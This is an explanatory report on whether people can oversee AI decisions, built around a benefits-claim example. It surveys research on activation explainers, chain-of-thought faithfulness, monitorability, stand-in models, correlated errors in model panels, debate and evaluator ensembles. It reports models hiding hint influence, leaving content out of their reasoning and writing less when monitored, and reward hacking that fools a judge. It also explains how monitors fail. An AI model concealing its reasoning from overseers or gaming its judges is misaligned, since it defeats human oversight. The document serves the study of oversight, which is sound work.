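Bazzani and Mossing tested information that was present in a text but hard to notice, such as an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B identified it more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. The explanations revealed information that the smaller model could not report when asked, but an overseer with a stronger model could have learned more by having it read the essay.

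### Explaining why a model did something

An official who has to justify a refusal needs to know what caused it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explainers help identify the causes of behaviour that arose without special training. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

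The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Claude predicted no better with natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or labelled features than with the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

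In the benefits example, if the explanations kept mentioning hidden income, that would therefore be a reason to rerun the ensemble with a payslip added, but the explanations could not replace the rerun. Explainers might be more useful where models exchange activations instead of text, but that use would need its own tests.

The amount of reading is also a problem. Seven outputs of 800 words contain about 7,500 tokens. Anthropic's explainers write around 500 tokens about each token, or about 2.8 million words in total, which would take more than 190 hours to read for one claim. On three of their four datasets, Torrielli and colleagues found that explaining a well-chosen 5% of positions was nearly as likely to produce a relevant explanation as explaining all of them. The official would still have almost ten hours of reading, much of it false in the details.

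## Does the reason given with a decision show how it was made?

An official will seldom have access to activations, or the time to read what explainers write about them. A decision usually comes with a reason in ordinary words, and how far the official can rely on that reason depends partly on where it came from.

The reason given with a decision can come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, often called its chain of thought. It can also come from an account that the same model, or a different one, writes afterwards. A third source is a stand-in, a much simpler model that an analyst fits to the original's behaviour. A language model may then turn the stand-in's numbers into sentences. In the benefits example, the letter is an after-the-fact account by a model that took no part in the decision. Nobody can look up the true reason in any of these cases, so researchers change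 something and check whether the stated reason fits what happens.

### Planting a hint

The hint test checks whether written reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question, and the researcher keeps its answer and reasoning.
2. The model receives the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
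3. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. For those cases, a judge reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers with cues that the models never mentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when a hint influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

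In Young's tests, hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning included an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure, but the increase is poor evidence of improvement because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

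The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as admitting a hint. For the professor hint, a method that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 97.3%, while a judge that assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint gave 53.9%. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. That hint changed only about 11% of answers, and Young ran each version once, so some switches may have been due to chance.

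This matters for layered ensembles because each draft an aggregator receives is, like the professor hint, an outside opinion about the right answer. The instruction to combine drafts may make an aggregator more likely to disclose that it used them, but an overseer shouldn't assume that its stated reasoning will identify the draft that influenced its answer.

An overseer who reads only the answers will see even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may also be brevity, since a multiple-choice answer doesn't need to include much. If the models in an ensemble pass on their answers without their reasoning, the trace may omit any mention of the hint.

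*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises one of the two main objections to hint tests. It argues that a model may leave out a hint because its reasoning is incomplete, without misrepresenting anything. If so, sampling the reasoning several times should turn up a mention. With a professor hint and 16 samples, the rate of mentions rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. With two other kinds of hint, more samples hardly helped. The distinction between incomplete and misleading reasoning is useful to a researcher, but an official who has only one run of the ensemble lacks the same information either way.

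Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that planted hints influence newer models less often, so the test has less to measure. A good score may then mean only that the hints were weak. Hint tests also work best when the influence is a single, identifiable cue. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, in which case there would be no particular sentence where the model should admit it.

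### How much reasoning is still visible

A model can disclose a reason in its chain of thought only if it writes the relevant step down, and the strongest models need to write less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that some have weakened faster than AISI expected.

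One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

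OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity improves a model's reasoning without written steps, as do some changes to its architecture. Lower perplexity means the model predicts unseen text better, which is roughly what developers aim for in the first stage of training. Later training by reward, and training on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well anyone can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

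There is some evidence that training can also help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a reward for reasoning that leaves a reader less uncertain about what the model's output will be. They tested it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor. Monitoring improved in all three, and the reward also helped with models that had not been degraded in this way. But it doesn't guarantee a complete account. If the reasoning discusses only the man's savings and concludes that the office should refuse, a reader can easily predict the refusal, even if the payslip caused it.

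AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. But inferring hidden income from a missing payslip takes much less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A second-layer model could probably make that inference without writing it down, so an investigator could conclude very little if the inference is missing from the written reasoning.

### Predicting the answer to a changed case

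Explanations that a model writes for its readers need a different test, one that checks whether readers learn how the model decides. In a prediction test, a reader sees a case and the model's answer, then predicts what the model will answer when some facts in the case change. The reader does this once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation correctly describes how the model decides, the second set of predictions should be better.

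Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the data, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two facts. Five other language models acted as readers. If A₀ is the readers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

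which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A reader who goes from 80% to 85% has gained 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, a score of 25%.

Every model's explanations raised the readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This gives scores of 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes. A perfect score was out of reach because models do not always answer the same case the same way. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%.

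Results for individual subjects vary widely around the averages, from 42.8% for diabetes cases to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue straight. About 6% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five readers predicted wrongly.

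The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. This is plausible, but the outsiders' explanations scored nearly as high. For the GPT-5 family, where the gap was largest, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the outsiders' 31.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what a capable model would consider important in such a case, and an explainer can know that without knowing how this particular model decided.

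*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared reasoning written before the answer with explanations written after it. Three small open models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The earlier reasoning raised the share of exactly right predictions by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points, but the later explanations raised it by only 2.8 to 4.5 points.

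The earlier reasoning has an advantage partly because it helps with reading the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. Up to about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain therefore did not depend on how Llama in particular works.

Explanations may help human readers too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a prediction test with people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. But an explanation could help people predict what a system will do without helping them notice when it is wrong.

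### Stand-in models

The best-known stand-in methods are LIME and SHAP. Both query the original model on altered versions of a case and express the result as a score for each fact. LIME makes many altered copies and fits a simple model g that keeps the following sum small:

Σ w(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the original's output for copy z, and the weight w(z) is larger for copies that closely resemble the case. SHAP takes the difference between the output for the case and a baseline output, and divides it among the facts using Shapley values, with facts in place of agents.

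Suppose another office's ensemble refuses 90% of the time when a claimant's payslip is missing and their savings are also over the limit, and 10% of the time otherwise. The table compares the true refusal rates with two sets of estimates. One set comes from a simple LIME-style fit that gives all four versions equal weight. The other comes from adding up the SHAP scores for the first version, with the last version as the baseline.

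| Payslip | Savings | True refusal rate | LIME-style fit | Sum of SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Over the limit | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Missing | Under the limit | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Supplied | Over the limit | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Supplied | Under the limit | 10% | −10% | 10% |

SHAP assigns 40 points to each fact, and with the baseline of 10 they add up to exactly 90. A reader could take this to mean that sending in the payslip would lower the refusal rate to 50%, when it would fall to 10%. The LIME-style fit is 20 points off in every row and gives a negative refusal rate. Both methods assign a separate effect to each fact, but this ensemble responds to the combination of facts.

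In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that errors like these are unavoidable. An explanation that matched the original model on every input could replace it, so an explanation that can't replace the model must be wrong about some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader usually doesn't know which cases those are. Even when the outputs agree, the explanation may rely on different facts. Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly.

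In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of a points-based model. A clinic adds one point if a chest-pain patient's heart trace is abnormal, one if a blood marker of heart damage is raised, and half a point if the patient is over 65. It subtracts one if there is a clear cause other than the heart. Patients with two points or more see a specialist the same day. Anyone can work out that a raised marker takes a patient over 65 with an abnormal trace and no other clear cause from 1.5 points to 2.5, which is enough to see the specialist. But when a doctor asks a chat assistant what would happen if only the marker changed, it replies that it depends on the overall picture.

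One reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. In the earlier example of three voters, the missing payslip and the unsigned tenancy agreement together guaranteed a refusal. A letter giving those two facts would be correct, but nobody could use it to decide other claims. Rudin's argument is strongest against stand-in models used to predict what the original will do, and weaker against a limited statement about one decision.

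Another reply is that a partial explanation can still be useful. A claimant who wants to know which document to send needs an explanation that is right about that document, even if it would be wrong for a self-employed claimant with three tenancies. Pafla and colleagues accept that stand-in models can help with analysis and debugging, but worry that people will mistake the explainer's concepts for the model's own. If an analyst gives LIME a column called "savings", it will return a score for savings whether or not the ensemble treats savings as a single concept.

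These replies work only if the analyst has checked the stand-in near the case, which takes further runs of the original. They also leave open Rudin's practical question of whether a simple model could have made the decision in the first place. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) describes a general trade-off in which more accurate models tend to be harder to interpret, but notes that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. Comparing a man's savings with a limit takes only arithmetic, but reading his tenancy agreement takes more, so an office might use language models to extract the facts and a published rule to decide.

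### Turning scores into sentences

Offices may want a language model to turn a table of scores into a letter. The model could reverse the direction of an effect, put the facts in the wrong order of importance, or add a reason that is not in the scores. An office can check for these mistakes by comparing the letter with the scores, which it cannot do for most model-written explanations.

Prose can also lose useful information without containing an obvious error. Hong and Roth used MExGen, another method that scores parts of a text by changing the input and observing the effect on the output. When they put the highest-scoring sentence of the passage into a fixed phrase beginning "The model mainly relies on", correct predictions rose by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points. When they had GPT-4o mini turn the selected evidence into a single fluent sentence, with instructions to add nothing, the gain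 fell to between 1.7 and 2.4 points.

The test does not show how often the rewritten sentences were false. The fixed phrase repeated the evidence word for word, and a paraphrase may have dropped details that the predictor needed. But exact wording alone is not enough, because the same kind of fixed phrase made almost no difference when it quoted single high-scoring words instead of a sentence, with results ranging from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.6. This favours quoting the relevant line of the file in a refusal letter over paraphrasing it.

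### The letter about the man's claim

The model that wrote the man's letter could have worked from the trace or only from his file and the decision. With the trace, it could have written a faithful letter, because the trace included the second-layer draft that treated the missing payslip as a sign of hidden income. Without it, the model had to guess the reason, and savings over the limit are a sensible guess. Such guesses may help readers predict an ensemble's decisions on average, as the outsiders' explanations did in Mayne and colleagues' study. But those outsiders had all given the same answer as the model they explained, while the model that wrote the letter never decided the claim and might have decided to pay it.

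The office can run its own version of the hint test, using real facts instead of planted hints. It runs old claims many times each, with and without the payslip, and selects those where the refusal rate changes a lot. It then counts how many of the refusal letters for those claims mention the payslip. This measures how reliable the letter-writer is across many claims, and the office needs to do it only once for each version of the system.

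To test this letter by prediction, the official would lower the savings in the man's file to below the limit. Anyone who believed the letter would expect the ensemble to approve the claim, but it would still refuse, so the letter would fail the test. It matters which detail the official changes, because a test that altered only the man's rent might never expose the mistake.

A stand-in would explain the refusal better than the letter does. There are four combinations of the payslip and the savings, and a hundred runs of each would produce 2,800 texts from the seven models. The payslip would get nearly all of the score and the savings almost none. The office could then tell the man, in a fixed sentence, that the missing payslip led to the refusal. It still would not know that a model had inferred hidden income. To learn that, someone would have to find the inference in the second-layer draft,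 or in that model's reasoning if the model wrote it down and the office kept it.

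## Do several models checking one another make up for what people cannot follow?

An official who can't tell why the ensemble refused a claim could ask other models whether they agree with the refusal. This is cheap and doesn't require anyone to understand the first decision. The hope is that models from different companies make different mistakes, so a majority of them will rarely be wrong.

The mathematical basis for this hope is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time. A majority of three is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. This rises to 90.1% for nine models and 98.3% for 25. All nine would be wrong only about once in 50,000 cases. But if the models always make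 the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time however many there are. The errors of real models are neither fully independent nor identical.

### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. In two of the three datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained some observations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

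The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the real panel. For n judges it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. On the first dataset r was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding judges with similarly correlated errors would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

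| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choice of hypothesis | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |

On the first dataset, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

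People often disagree about the right answers for such sentences, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of them agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with fixed right answers. A panel can still help when there are no cases with known answers to show which judge is best. On the first dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 67.5% for the average judge. An office that hasn't tested its models may therefore do better with a panel than with one judge picked at random, but it should not treat nine approvals as nine separate reasons for confidence.

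### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

A fair comparison of models has to allow for agreement by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A simple measure of similarity is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so two models with this accuracy that agree on 91% of questions score 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

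Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the result may not apply to drafts and letters.

More recent studies also find strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models have about 1.2 effective votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 for 15 small models on estimation questions, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. These correlations are based on how far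 off each estimate was, so they can't be compared directly with Kohli's 0.391 to see whether similarity is still growing.

Using models from different companies did little to make errors more independent in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

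Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). A judge that picks the best draft in a layered ensemble may therefore favour a draft with the mistakes it would have made itself.

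### When a vote does worse than one model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer was often outvoted.

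At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know the answer but that no voting rule can recover it. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because each question had four options and at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The comparison with Gemini also slightly understates the value of voting. The majority beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%, and an office would need its own test cases to know that Gemini was the one to use.

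*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that voting, routing and cascades are limited by β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. These methods always return an answer that one of the models gave, so their accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β was about 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2.3%. Effective votes are calculated from the same kind of correlation, so they may understate how often all the models fail together.

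The ceiling is usually somewhat higher than the best single model's accuracy, but the gap is hard to close. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models was right on 92.3%, and choosing a model with the right answer whenever there was one would have given 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of predicting from the question which model to use, and none closed more than a small part of that gap. One gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths, and GPT-5-mini chose the same model every time.

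Chen's limit does not apply to an aggregator that writes a new answer, because the new answer could be right where every draft was wrong. However, the aggregator would have to find the error without help from any draft.

### Shared errors that nobody notices

Disagreement between models is a useful warning, since at least one of them must be wrong. But if two checkers make the same mistake, the overseer gets no warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement, and define it as two models accepting the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, the rate of false agreement is

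p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept a false claim only 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the rate rises to about 2.5%, which means the weaker checker also accepts about half of the false claims that the better one accepts.

The formula also helps explain why mixing model families reduces false agreement so little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, using simple classifiers that read each model's activations to decide whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the false agreement comes from the first term,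 p₁p₂, so a more accurate checker from the same family may be a better choice than a weaker one from another company.

Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, one of its answers must be wrong. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. This check misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own answers on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false.

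They also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. Within a dataset, 31% to 48% of the claims in the top tenth of the ranking were false, compared with 5% to 18% of accepted claims picked at random. Such a ranking would help an office decide which approved cases a person should read first. But the detector was much less accurate on datasets it had not been trained on, and it needs access to the models' activations.

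In the benefits example, the second-layer model inferred hidden income from the missing payslip. If the office asks another model whether this inference is reasonable, that model may have learned the same association from similar text. Its agreement would then be weak evidence that the inference is correct, just as several explainers can agree on a wrong label for a feature.

### When traces make checkers too suspicious

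In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a problem opposite to the common worry that a model overseer will be too easily impressed by a thorough-looking account of the work. They gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations were correct. The other half broke one requirement, and the evidence for these always included a customer review that revealed the error.

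The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and changed only the trace. Some versions had no trace, some had a four-step summary, and others had a list of the requirements with a statement that the assistant had checked each one. The most elaborate version included a claim that the assistant had re-examined the requirement that the faulty recommendation broke.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors with every kind of trace, but more detailed traces led them to reject much more correct work. Without labels on the evidence, they rejected 39% of correct recommendations when there was no trace and 60% when there was a detailed one. They were about as good as before at telling good work from bad, but they needed less doubt to reject a recommendation. In a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them correct, overseers with the detailed trace would catch about seven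 more errors than those with no trace and reject about 105 more correct recommendations. The detailed trace would be worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting correct work.

The effect varied greatly between models. With the most elaborate trace, Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of false rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen's confidence was also almost the same when it wrongly rejected correct work as when it rightly accepted it, so an office couldn't use that confidence to filter out the mistakes.

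Part of the problem is easy to fix. In about 60% of the false rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that a review didn't identify its restaurant. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, this reason disappeared and false rejections fell sharply. For the three models most affected, the false rejection rate still rose as the trace became more detailed, because they often treated a requirement as broken if no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

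These results do not show that model overseers are hard to fool in general, because the evidence against each faulty recommendation was always in the text they were given. A trace might do more harm where an error is hidden. An office could still apply the finding with little effort by marking every fact with its source document and testing its checkers on decisions it knows to be correct as well as on faulty ones.

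### The case for model checkers

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. In the earlier example of ticking amounts on a form, finding a combination with the right total could take a very long time, but checking a proposed combination only requires adding up its amounts. A model that couldn't have written a program may still find an input that makes the program fail. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat.

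Checks against outside facts are stronger still, because they don't depend on whether models agree. A program either passes a correct test or fails it, and the man's bank statements either total more than the limit or don't. If a model suggests the test and ordinary software runs it, the result doesn't depend on what the models have in common.

Many questions have no such test. Researchers have tried debate for these, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge might miss a flaw alone but recognise it when the opposing model points it out.

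*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which debate helped people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, with three short turns each. About half the participants started with a false belief. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer, which was sometimes the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

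People who had read a debate were still wrong in more than two cases out of five, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgments in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3%, but discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Debate was less reliable with models as judges. When the judges were given no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three.

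The mix of models did matter when judges discussed the case. In seven-judge panels of a single model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 8.6%. In mixed panels, they gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personas, so the improvement may not come only from using different models. Still, these results are better evidence for mixing models than the voting results are.

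*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic is useful. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second said whether the solution was right and why, and a weaker model made the final decision. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but before adding a critic, an office could test whether it recognises correct solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge keeps doing its own checking.

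Debate may be more valuable during training. A model trained to win a judge's approval can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the model's accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

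In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge whether or not the criticism was sound. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words, although this also restricted legitimate arguments. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it.

Weak judges may find it easier to follow models that cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two models work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, the method improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but made them slightly worse for the two stronger ones. The weakest judge is probably the closest to an official overseeing more knowledgeable models. However, if both models make the same error, they will have no difference to work through.

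### Who checks the last checker?

If the office doesn't trust the ensemble, it can add a model to judge it, and if it doesn't trust the judge, it can add another model to check the judge. Each added model can also be wrong, and may share the errors of the models before it. The model judges that trace failures have the same problem.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges each give a refusal letter 8 out of 10. The letter may deserve an 8, or all three judges may have overrated a letter that deserves a 5. The scores are the same in both cases, and adding more judges with the same bias would not change that. Finding the error takes information from outside the panel, such as an exact test or another measure of quality whose errors are unrelated to the judges'.

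The problem gets worse when a system writes many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Averaging the judges' scores removes much of their individual error but not the error they share. The more drafts the system tries, the more likely it is to find one whose score is raised by that shared error.

A chain of models checking models can end with a procedure that people can trust without trusting any model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol that accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. A simple algorithm runs the protocol and needs only a few human judgments. If a false claim has at most a one in two chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten. Choosing the checks at random can make them independent,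 so the models don't have to make different mistakes.

Having models check one another works for claims that divide into parts somebody can check. A claim about the man's savings is one example, because anyone can compare the bank statements with the limit. But nothing in the file can settle whether a missing payslip means hidden income, and another hundred models would be reading the same file. The office would have to ask the man or his employer. Otherwise the last checker is the official, who would have to notice a mistake that every model had approved.

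## Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes?

An official who makes the final check on a refusal usually has a letter explaining the decision. To test whether such explanations help, researchers show people a model's answers, some of them wrong, with different kinds of explanation or none, and compare how well people decide which answers to accept. An explanation can improve these decisions, and so do well in the test, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

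### Counting right and wrong answers separately

A convincing explanation makes people accept more answers. This helps when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong, so a single accuracy figure can hide the effect. Suppose a system gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Without explanations, people accept 30 of each, so they judge 50 of the 100 answers correctly. With explanations that are convincing but uninformative, they accept 40 of each. They still judge 50 correctly, but they accept ten more wrong answers. Informative explanations would help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so they might accept 40 of the right answers and only 20 of the wrong ones.

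If a system is right with probability q, and people accept a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

Here b measures overreliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong. If the system is right 95% of the time, people who accept every output are also right 95% of the time but never catch a mistake.

### Science problems that readers could not solve

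In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. They gave each participant, a high-school graduate, eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants received a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

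The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
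|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
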